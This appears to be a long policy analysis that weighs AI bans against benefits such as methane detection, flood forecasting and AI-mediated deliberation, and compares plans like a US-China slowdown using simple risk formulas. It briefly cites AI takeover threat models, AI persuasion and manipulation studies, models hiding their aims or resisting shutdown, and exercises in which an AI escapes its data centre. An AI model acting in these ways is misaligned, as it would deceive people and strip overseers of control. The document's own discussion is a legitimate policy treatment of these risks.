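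Such a tax would be very high, and companies would try to move their profits abroad. Owners would also need some of the money to replace worn-out chips. But a government would not have to compensate everyone fully to prevent serious hardship.

Payments would be affordable at the present scale. Paying $25,000 each to the 208,000 people in Goldman's count would cost $5.2 billion, less than 1% of the increase in AI hardware investment. If AI displaced one in 11 of the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States, the same payment would cost about $360 billion. Paying that over ten years would be manageable, but paying it during a single recession would be much harder.

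One payment might not be enough for displaced workers. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), Lichtenberg reported Goldman's findings that displaced workers can suffer long-lasting harm, that finding a job takes about five weeks longer, and that people aged 35 and over are hit hardest. Insurance that covered part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one would help people who found work but never recovered their salary.

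Retraining has a mixed record. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues found that American programmes that work with employers to train people for particular industries raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. These programmes select applicants carefully, so they would be hard to expand to millions of people. They also need an industry that is still hiring. Retraining is therefore better suited to narrow AI, which would leave other jobs for people to move into, such as a displaced driver learning to install heat pumps. It would work poorly with AGI, which could learn most new office jobs faster than the trainees.

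None of these measures makes AI easier to control, so they complement a capability ban but cannot replace it. They also depend on governments continuing to pay. Under the "intelligence curse" described by Drago and Laine, rulers would have less reason to pay once they no longer relied on workers' taxes. Workers would be in a stronger position if legislators created the taxes and benefits now, while employers still need most workers.

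## Counting the uses for social and ecological repair

Wages and employment figures leave out some of what people gain from AI and would lose under a ban. An engineer who repairs a leaking gas well helps slow global warming, and neighbours who settle a dispute may find it easier to cooperate next time.

Ecological repair means restoring or protecting damaged ecosystems and the climate. Social repair means rebuilding trust, cooperation and public services. AI tools already help with some of this work, but announcements about them often describe what a system can detect or write rather than what anyone has repaired.

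### How to count a benefit

An assessor first has to measure an outcome, such as the damage avoided in a flood, and compare it with the best result people could get without AI. The assessor then subtracts the cost of running the system, such as staff and electricity, and the harm done by its mistakes. Finally, the assessor checks which kinds of ban would remove the system.

Suppose a river authority's ordinary flood warnings prevent $10 million of damage a year. With an AI forecast that costs $1 million a year, the warnings prevent $13 million. The AI prevents an extra $3 million of damage, so its net benefit is $2 million a year, not $13 million. If the forecast comes from a specialised model, the area would lose that $2 million under a full ban but not under a ban on superintelligence.

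### Methane leaks

*AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), from the United Nations information service UNRIC, reports that methane traps about 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over 20 years but stays in the atmosphere for only about a decade. Stopping a large leak therefore slows warming quickly. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which looks for leaks in data from more than 30 satellite instruments and notifies the governments and companies responsible.

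The instruments measure how much sunlight the ground reflects at each wavelength. Methane absorbs some wavelengths, so a standard formula can mark the places where that light is missing. Some minerals and buildings look similar to methane. UNEP now also uses U-Nets, a type of neural network that labels each pixel in an image as methane or background.

*Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 200 satellite images containing 311 leaks. The formula found 225 of the leaks but raised 79,273 false alarms. Five U-Nets used together found 207 leaks and raised 1,501 false alarms. If an analyst needs ten seconds to dismiss each false alarm, dismissing them all would take about 220 hours with the formula and about four hours with the U-Nets.

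So the AI saves time, although it missed slightly more leaks. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because UNEP's analysts never worked through 79,000 automatic alarms. They looked at the formula's images by eye, and the list of 311 leaks came from their own judgements. A fairer comparison would be how many leaks the same team confirms in a week with and without the U-Nets. UNEP's claim that AI lets its analysts process 12 to 15 times as much data is closer to that comparison.

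During the system's first eleven months, analysts confirmed 2,851 leaks with its help, and UNEP sent 834 notifications. Some of these alerts led operators to stop leaks. In Oman, operators repaired a faulty valve and a leaking pipe within 48 hours of hearing from UNEP. In Libya, wind had blown out a flare at an oil field, and gas escaped unburned until the operator relit the flare in June 2025. Růžička and colleagues describe four such successes, but only the Libyan one began with a detection by the new models. In the other three, they ran the models on archived images to check whether the leaks had stopped.

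Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reported that by November 2026 UNEP had counted 46 major methane sources in 13 countries that had stopped leaking. UNEP compared the effect to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year, a comparison that is easy to misread. Sam Baker explains in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* that the first 41 sources had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023. They emitted this methane before they stopped leaking, and the amount saved depends on how long each leak would otherwise have continued, which nobody can observe.

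Only 13% of satellite alerts about methane leaks get any response from the government or company responsible, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). UNEP wants countries to investigate and fix 80% of major leaks by 2030. Suppose satellites find 1,000 leaks and every response ends in a repair. At a 13% response rate, owners would repair 130 leaks. They would repair 260 if better AI doubled the number found, and 800 if the response rate rose to 80% with no improvement in the AI.

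### Forests, fishing and floods

A randomised trial in Peru gives better evidence that detection can lead to action. The political scientists Tara Slough, Jacob Kopas and Johannes Urpelainen studied 76 indigenous communities in the Amazon. Some received satellite alerts about forest clearing, along with training and payments for members who went to investigate. Forest loss in those communities fell by about half in the first year compared with the others, and by less in the second. The trial tested the alerts, training and payments together, so it cannot show how much the alerts contributed.

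The evidence on fishing covers only detection. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, researchers from the non-profit Global Fishing Watch used AI to find ships in satellite radar images. They estimated that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems. Many of those vessels may have been fishing legally, and detecting them does not show whether a coastguard stopped any of them.

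Specialised AI has clearly improved flood forecasts. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that their model could predict extreme floods on rivers without gauges five days ahead about as reliably as the leading global system could on the day itself. Five extra days are valuable if people receive the warning and have somewhere to go. To count the benefit, an assessor would need to know how many people moved or protected their property because of the longer notice.

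Species monitoring is further from a measured outcome, because counting a declining species more accurately does not protect its habitat. Software does save biologists a lot of tedious work by identifying birds in sound recordings and mammals in photographs from automatic cameras.

### Electricity, water and land

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, which would raise their share of world electricity demand from 1.5% to about 3%. These figures include ordinary computing such as email and video streaming, but AI is growing faster than the rest. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

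If simple AI text queries replaced every internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. If one query in a hundred used a thousand times as much energy, the total would be about 11 times as high, or up to 44 TWh. Energy use per task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but companies keep introducing more demanding uses.

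The IEA's totals do not separate specialised models from general-purpose ones. UNEP says it designed its methane models to need only modest computing resources, and the same is probably true of most software that identifies birds or counts trees. It would be wrong to blame these tools for the electricity that chatbots and agents use, or to treat their benefits as compensation for it. The first 41 methane sources released the equivalent of 33.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over roughly three years. The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes a year in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes a year now.

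AI could also save energy, for example by running factories and power grids more efficiently. The IEA estimates that known uses could save 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the energy the world's consumers use, if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them. But it also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%. These figures are too close to show whether AI would save energy overall. The IEA adds that energy policy matters much more than the growth effect. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* emphasises the gap between rapid construction and slow adoption. In an IEA survey of energy companies, the largest barrier to adoption was a lack of digital skills.

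Water is harder to count because both data centres' cooling systems and the power stations that supply them use it. The IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI put data centres' total water use at about 560 billion litres a year, rising to about 1,200 billion by 2030. S&P Global's *UN chief urges AI firms to disclose environmental impact* (2026) reports that AI's water use could match the needs of 1.3 billion Africans. Shared among that many people, the IEA's figure for 2030 comes to about 2.5 litres a day each, which is enough to drink but not to cook and wash. The comparison must therefore use either a higher forecast or a very narrow definition of need. Better disclosure would help settle such differences, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked AI companies to provide it.

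Data centres take up little of the world's land, but their effects on land and water are mostly local. A large site in a dry region can strain a town's water supply even if data centres use little water globally, and its buildings and power lines may replace farmland or habitat.

### Helping groups to agree

The best-known experiments on social repair used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach understanding through discussion. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting rule picks the winner. The members criticise that statement, the machine revises it, and they vote again.

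In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine on 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. This is a modest advantage, since the figure would have been 50% if they had no preference. Groups that used the machine also ended up less divided, unlike groups that talked without a mediator. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to reflect the UK population, gave similar results.

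Speed may matter more than the small gain in quality. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that the machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. They also found that once people had submitted criticisms, the machine gave minority views more weight than their numbers justified, which some people would call a bias and others a protection.

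Later experiments have had AI join the conversation as a facilitator. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, divided 414 people into 138 groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some information that the others lacked, so the group could find the right answer only by sharing it. In some groups GPT-5, which had not been told the right answer, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against early agreement.

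Every member chose the right candidate in 32.6% of the groups without the AI and 56.5% of the groups with it, a difference of about one group in four. The sample was small, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. No group had a human facilitator, so the experiment shows only that the AI is better than no help. Córdova and colleagues chose this comparison because most meetings have no facilitator. The comparison is reasonable for a weekly staff meeting but less so for a peace negotiation.

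Better decisions do not necessarily make people feel better about each other. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money between charities, and members reported almost the same satisfaction, and felt about equally heard, with and without an AI facilitator. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reported more encouraging results for hostile conversations. One person in an online political argument had an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither changed position on the policy.

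Governments have used simpler software. In 2015, years before ChatGPT, Taiwan used Pol.is, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's, to consult the public about regulating Uber. The software uses ordinary statistics to group people who vote alike and to highlight statements that several groups support. The government drew on the results when it wrote new rules.

All of these tools require people to read and respond. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to remove this requirement by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would let far more people take part, but they would no longer have to listen to anyone who disagreed with them, and that listening is much of what makes deliberation useful for rebuilding trust.

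### Persuasion and manipulation

An AI that can help people agree may also be able to push them towards a conclusion. In the *DeliberationBench* (2026) experiments, 44% of participants said that talking to a language model, for ten minutes on average, had changed their views on American political issues. The study compared these conversations with deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study an issue and discuss it with each other. The polls had reduced the gap between the parties' supporters, but the conversations with AI showed no sign of doing so. A private talk with a chatbot therefore seems a poor substitute for a discussion with political opponents.

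Persuasion can be a form of repair. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot did this by presenting facts that answered each person's reasons for believing the theory.

The same ability can also persuade people of false claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that cares only about winning would therefore have a reason to choose a less accurate model.

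Manipulation can also happen without any argument. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of people and AI agents had to agree on how to describe something. Groups with many agents agreed on vaguer wording that drew less on human experience, and the people in them resisted the agents' phrases less. An outsider might not be able to tell this agreement from one that people had reached by themselves, so a government that consults the public online would need to check that the participants are people.

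The operator of a mediation system could bias the result too. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that changing the Habermas Machine's voting rule can give a minority more influence. This is useful if everyone knows about it, but a ministry could also change the rule secretly to get the statement it wanted. Before using such a system, a government should publish the voting rule and the model's instructions, and let outsiders repeat the count.

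### Which tools would survive a ban

The table shows what would happen to the main tools under each policy. A full ban would usually remove only the AI part of the work. UNEP's analysts, for example, could go back to examining the formula's images by eye, but they would cover far less of the world.

| Tool | What it runs on | Specialised AI only | Capability ban | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
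| Methane, forest and ship detection | Small image models | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Weather and flood forecasting | Specialised prediction models | Continues | Continues, though very large new models might need permission | Stops |
| Pol.is | Statistical grouping of votes | Continues | Continues | Depends on how the law defines AI |
| Habermas Machine | Adapted language models | Stops | Continues if existing language models stay legal | Stops |
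| GPT-5 as a facilitator | General-purpose chatbot | Stops | Continues if existing chatbots stay legal | Stops |

The ecological tools are mostly specialised, so a capability ban would lose very little of the benefit measured so far. A full ban would give up that benefit and gain little safety.

Whether the social tools remain available depends on what happens to general-purpose models. The Habermas Machine does only one job, but it is general-purpose by Wang and colleagues' standard because its developers adapted it from a pretrained language model. A strict policy of building only specialised AI would therefore prohibit it, and would also take chatbots away from people who use them for manipulation. A capability ban that left existing models alone would allow both uses, so governments would still need rules about political persuasion, such as a duty to disclose when a message comes from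 AI.

These tools do not need anything close to superintelligence. DeepMind built the original Habermas Machine on Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion adjustable values, trained on 1.4 trillion words or pieces of words. Training it took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. That is below the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI treaty, the strictest of the detailed drafts, so a developer could still seek approval to train a similar model from scratch.

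ControlAI's draft might cause more difficulty, because one of the precursor skills it lists is manipulating people into harmful acts. Developers who trained an AI mediator to predict which wording people will accept might have to show that it could not also manipulate people in this way. That seems fair, because the two skills are closely related.

Supporters of AGI could reply that the largest benefits have not arrived yet. A system that outperformed every human scientist might invent cheap clean energy or a way to restore damaged coral reefs. The recent results in mathematics are a reason to take this hope seriously. An assessor should still list it separately from the leaks that engineers have already repaired, and weigh it against the risk of first building such a system.

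### The objection that the problems are political

Many critics think AI addresses the wrong part of these problems. With methane, for example, companies often know how to stop a leak and can sell the gas they save. In *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026), Riley Duren, who runs the monitoring group Carbon Mapper, says, "It's not a visibility challenge anymore." The article reports that President Trump announced the end of American methane rules in October, days after a satellite spotted a large plume near the Texas rally where he was speaking. The European Parliament had just voted to delay the EU's rules by three years.

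*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critics of AI mediation who make a similar argument about democracy. Volpe argues that a machine built to produce consensus may conflict with real deliberation, in which people must be free to go on disagreeing. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that technical solutions take the politics out of political problems. For instance, if residents oppose a factory because it pollutes their river, a statement that everyone can accept may leave out the pollution, and a lawyer or an election might serve the residents better.

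Who runs the process also matters. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) found that the projects shared several unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. A company that organises the public's discussion of its own products can choose the questions, and that choice may matter more than how fairly its software summarises the answers.

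The critics are right that better detection cannot replace the will to act, but it can help people who already have that will. California uses satellite data to enforce its methane rules, and China cracked down on CFC-11 after scientists reported rising emissions. In both cases there was a law to enforce, but most methane alerts are not backed by one.

The further claim, that AI diverts effort from political solutions, is harder to establish. Critics would have to show that the money or staff would otherwise have gone to inspection, conservation or public services. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, but most of that money is unlikely to have gone to such work, since the companies were spending it to make a profit. Diversion is more plausible when a city council with a fixed budget buys a consultation platform and cuts the staff who used to meet residents.

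Political work can take a very long time without AI. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and campaigners changed the American rules for deciding who receives a donated kidney. After 20 years and many rounds of consultation, they agreed on a formula that weighs ten factors, and both doctors and patients' groups praised it. Software like the Habermas Machine might have sped up drafting and collecting opinions, but the participants would still have had to decide how much an older patient's claim should count against a younger one's.

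## Comparing the options and choosing between them

To choose between these policies, someone has to weigh the medicines, forecasts and theorems that a ban would give up against the catastrophe it might prevent. A simple formula puts both on one scale:

value = (1 − *P*) × (1 + *sG*)

*P* is the chance of catastrophe, *G* is the gain from all AI, and *s* is the share of that gain a policy keeps. A world with no AI and no catastrophe is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The inputs below are illustrative. *G* is 0.2, which means AI would make the world 20% better off.

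### A worked comparison

Suppose continued development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. It keeps the whole gain, so it is worth 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08.

A narrow-only policy, which bans everything except specialised AI, might keep 60% of the gain. If the ban holds, the risk falls to 1% and the policy is worth 0.99 × 1.12, or about 1.109. If the ban fails, the risk rises to 12%, because careful developers stop while careless ones carry on in secret. Law-abiding people still give up 40% of the gain, so the result is only 0.88 × 1.12, or about 0.986. If the ban holds with probability *q*, the policy beats continued development when

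1.109*q* + 0.986(1 − *q*) > 1.08,

which requires *q* to be above about 0.77. A government that expected its ban to fail one time in three should not adopt it.

Now suppose the risk is 25% if development continues and 27% if a ban fails. Continuing is worth 0.75 × 1.2, or 0.90, and the narrow-only policy beats it if its ban has more than a 28% chance of holding. A full ban keeps none of the gain but cuts the risk to 0.5% if it holds. With a 90% chance of holding, it is worth 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.73, or about 0.97. That is better than continuing, but it beats the narrow-only policy only if exemptions cut that policy's chance of holding below about 52%.

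| Policy | Value at lower risk (10% if development continues) | Value at higher risk (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued development | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| Narrow-only, ban holds | 1.109 | 1.109 |
| Narrow-only, ban fails | 0.986 | 0.818 |
| Full ban holds | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Full ban fails | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The 90% is generous to the full ban, because so many harmless users would have a reason to break it.

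A capability ban that left today's chatbots legal would keep more of the gain than a narrow-only policy, perhaps 80%. If both policies held, the ban would be worth more as long as the risk remaining under it was below about 4.4%. So the case for giving up existing chatbots depends on whether they add more than about three percentage points of risk.

The results are also sensitive to *G*. If *G* were above about 0.29 at the lower risk, or about 1.5 at the higher risk, continued development would beat even a narrow-only ban that was certain to hold.

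### What the formula omits

The formula treats catastrophe as a single event with no date. A ban that holds for 15 years and then collapses may only postpone the danger, but people would have had 15 more years to live and to study the problem.

It also ignores how easily people can correct a mistake. Parliament can repeal an unnecessary ban, but extinction is permanent. This favours restriction when the evidence is poor, provided that Parliament could repeal the ban in practice.

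An average gain of 20% could mean that everyone is slightly better off, or that a fifth of people become twice as well off and the rest gain nothing. Many voters would accept much less risk for the second outcome than for the first.

The formula counts a catastrophe as the loss of today's world. If extinction also prevents all future generations from existing, the loss is far larger.

### The cost of delay

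Nick Bostrom considered future generations in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If people eventually settle other galaxies, every year of delay means an enormous number of possible lives are never lived. But that future could last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny part of it, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

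Bostrom reaches a very different result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he considers only people already alive. They will all die eventually, and superintelligence might cure ageing, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it is built and they survive. Even a 97% chance that it kills them would leave them with slightly more expected life, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42 years. In his models, a short pause just before full deployment is still often the best choice.

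About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 25%, each person who dies during a delay loses a 75% chance of a much longer life. On this view, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile for existing people if it lowers the risk by more than roughly 0.6 percentage points. A reduction of that size should be easy while researchers are learning quickly, but it would be hard if safety research stalled.

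The economist Charles Jones weighs extinction against growth in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Under these assumptions, society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). Jones estimates that the current ratio for Americans is about six, which is below that threshold.

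If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the figure is 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when *c* is about 55, which takes 40 years. By then the accumulated risk of extinction is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If extra income loses its value faster, the figure can be 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 after about four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is under 5%. Jones also finds that people would accept much more risk if AI lengthened their lives, so medical progress is a better argument against delay than economic growth is.

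Waiting also leaves other dangers in place. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out in *Introducing Plan A* that nuclear war and engineered pandemics could happen while the world waits for safer AI. He therefore thinks a delay of decades is justified, but not one of centuries.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published "Plan A" in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, a 2029 deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040.

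In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the two governments first declare their chips and stop all new training, though existing models keep running. Training resumes in 2030 under a shared limit on the models' abilities, which both countries raise together. In 2035 they stop at AI that matches the best human experts in every field, keep it in guarded data centres, and use it to study how to make stronger AI safe.

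Plan A is therefore a capability ban whose limit changes over time. It allows specialised AI and, eventually, AGI, which the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw, according to its summary.

Companies would have to publish almost everything about how they train models, so that outsiders could spot dangerous methods and competitors could catch up. The plan also tries to make progress reversible by having China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where each country could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

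Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated how well each plan would work if a government began trying it in early 2029. Five of the authors also estimated how likely each plan is to happen. Hamamoto reports both sets of figures.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the extra time for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
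| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company uses part of its lead for safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers. Lifland's co-author Greenblatt (2025) put the takeover risk at 7% for a similar plan with strong international cooperation. A year later, the authors' estimates for Plan A ranged from 19% to 30%. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, though it comes from people who were recommending the top-ranked plan.

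### Plan S

Plan S is the harder alternative. Governments would stop progress at the frontier indefinitely and ban research on better algorithms, but people could keep using existing models. It is similar to the MIRI treaty. In the discussion of its launch post, an AI Futures Project author said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

In a July podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, explained why he still prefers Plan A. He expects a shutdown to break down eventually, after which the race would resume at full speed. Legal projects that keep developing AI can also stay ahead of a covert one. And he thinks AI at about human level would bring most of the benefits while remaining weak enough to control. He would consider switching if Plan S proved more feasible and more stable.

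The formula can be used to estimate how stable Plan S would have to be to beat Plan A. With Lifland's figure, Plan A is worth 0.72 × 1.2, or about 0.86. Suppose Plan S keeps 60% of the gain with a 1% risk of catastrophe if it lasts, and otherwise collapses into a race with a 75% risk. It then beats Plan A only if its chance of lasting is above about 70%. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would fall below that threshold after about seven years, and one with a 1% chance after about 35.

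History supports both expectations. The START and New START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, as Alexander observes. So someone who thinks safe superintelligence needs a decade of research could reasonably choose Plan A, but if the research needs 40 years, the treaty would have to be very durable.

Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S because he expects people who study AI safety with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

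### Objections to Plan A

Many critics say that the United States or China would never agree. China's agreement is more doubtful in one respect, because Plan A assumes that China fears falling behind. If Chinese companies catch up, China loses that reason to sign, although the United States gains one.

A critic of the AI Futures Project objected that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI learn on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The American and Chinese presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. Without an agreement, the two countries could have destroyed much of each other's economies.

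No instrument can show that an AI project has become dangerous, as radar can show that missiles are on their way. A government might therefore destroy the data centres because of a disputed expert opinion, or because it expected its rival to lose more. One of the plan's authors replied that case-by-case bargaining over public research would still be better than the present secrecy. That may be true, but it gives a cautious president little reason to put the economy within a rival's reach. An arbitration panel and a compulsory waiting period could improve the plan.

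The same critic objected to surveillance, because most AI would run on computers that governments could physically monitor, at a time when people used AI for nearly everything. The authors answered that the plan would still work if it allowed far more private use and dropped its ban on new open-weight models. Those changes seem worth making.

Plan A slows algorithmic progress and lets the number of chips grow, so if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the chips, the race would resume with many more of them. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the research on AI-enabled coups, would instead limit chips and let algorithms improve. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was reasonable, but that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

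The journalist Timothy B. Lee does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and he finds the whole scenario implausible. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably close, but he agrees that anyone who doesn't think so should oppose Plan A.

### Amodei's pacing plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects it to bring great benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

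He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators placed inside AI companies. It would also slow frontier AI development and limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

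The length of the wait matters a lot. Suppose a company releases a model every 120 days and cannot start the next until its staff can use the last one to help build it. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff could keep using the older model while they waited.

This approach is closest to Plan C+ in Lifland's table. It is neither a capability ban nor a narrow-only policy, since general-purpose models would keep improving without a fixed ceiling. Its advantage is that one country could enact it without waiting for a treaty. But it depends on Amodei's belief that careful companies can make the risk very small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI are reasons to ask for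 a better argument.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose both banning advanced AI and restricting who can have it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. This slow pace would give society time to notice and correct problems.

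They would put the defences outside the model. A bank can block a fraudulent payment whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email that led to it. DNA suppliers can screen orders, and software companies can use AI to find faults before attackers do. They argue that restrictions on models are hard to enforce and leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so one failure could affect everyone.

The evidence since then is mixed. In Goldman's latest count, only a quarter of American workplaces used AI, which fits the view that adoption is slow. But general-purpose models have solved famous mathematical problems, and AI companies can adopt their own products immediately. Kokotajlo complains that these companies are automating their own jobs before anyone else's.

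In the formula, resilience lowers *P* without lowering *s*. If continued development carries a 10% risk, resilience measures that cut it to about 7.6% would do as well as a narrow-only ban that was certain to hold. If the risk starts at 25%, they would have to remove about 70% of it to match the ban. Resilience is therefore a good first policy for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but a poor response to a system that could defeat the defences and cause extinction, since recovery would then be impossible.

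### What the public wants

Support for a ban depends partly on the wording of the question. In a YouGov survey for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans", and 87% favoured making developers prove that their systems were safe before release.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. In it, 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, while only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. Neither figure measures how many people would give up ChatGPT.

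Earlier surveys show that wording can affect how many people say they support a pause. In 2023, between 58% and 61% of Americans polled by YouGov supported a six-month pause, depending on how the question was worded. The research group Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

All these surveys took place before the Hugging Face break-in, so opinion may have changed. They suggest a capability ban could be popular, but they are weak evidence that voters would keep supporting one for decades if it delayed new medicines or China seemed to be cheating.

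### An order of decisions

1. **Estimate the risk of continuing.** With the illustrative numbers above and an even chance that the ban holds, a narrow-only policy beats continued development once the risk of continuing is above about 15%. Someone whose estimate is well below that should start with resilience and access controls.

2. Take the steps that help under every policy. Governments can track chips, require companies to report incidents, screen DNA orders and protect whistleblowers without deciding whether to ban anything.

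3. Decide what to limit. If the main fear is loss of control, a capability limit that leaves small specialised systems alone covers most of the danger at the lowest cost. Dangerous biology tools and weapons need their own rules under any policy.

4. **Decide who moves first.** Plan A begins with a treaty, but in August the AI Futures Project suggested that domestic regulation might come first, Hamamoto reports. One reason is that Chinese developers learn from American models, so slowing American companies would slow both. One of its options is to make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers, which would leave less for research.

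5. Prepare for failure. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, wants people to work hard for a global pause but argues against cautious companies stopping alone whatever their rivals do. If no pause comes, he wants the companies that take safety seriously to stop together for as long as their lead lasts and spend that time on safety research. This is dangerous, as he admits, and it gives companies a convenient excuse to keep building. A company that relies on it should publish how large its lead is and when it will stop.

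### Signs that should change the choice

| Sign | Change it supports |
|---|---|
| Models hide their aims or resist shutdown after developers thought they had fixed the problem | A lower limit, or a move from Plan A to Plan S |
| Developers correctly predict how several new generations of models will behave in unfamiliar situations | A higher limit |
| A rival adopts matching rules and admits inspectors | A move from domestic rules to a joint ban |
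| A major power starts refusing inspections, or many chips go missing | A move from an indefinite halt to a moving limit, with the fallback plan ready |
| Companies train general-purpose models under exemptions for specialised AI | Exemptions only for systems below the general compute limit |
| Dangerous training becomes possible on a few dozen chips | Less reliance on the ban and more spending on defences |
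| AI research stays slow even after AI does most of the work | Resilience instead of a ban |

It is better to set the thresholds before the signs appear. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. He says the players in charge often let the situation get out of control and then tried to shut everything down after an incident, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, by which time it was usually too late.
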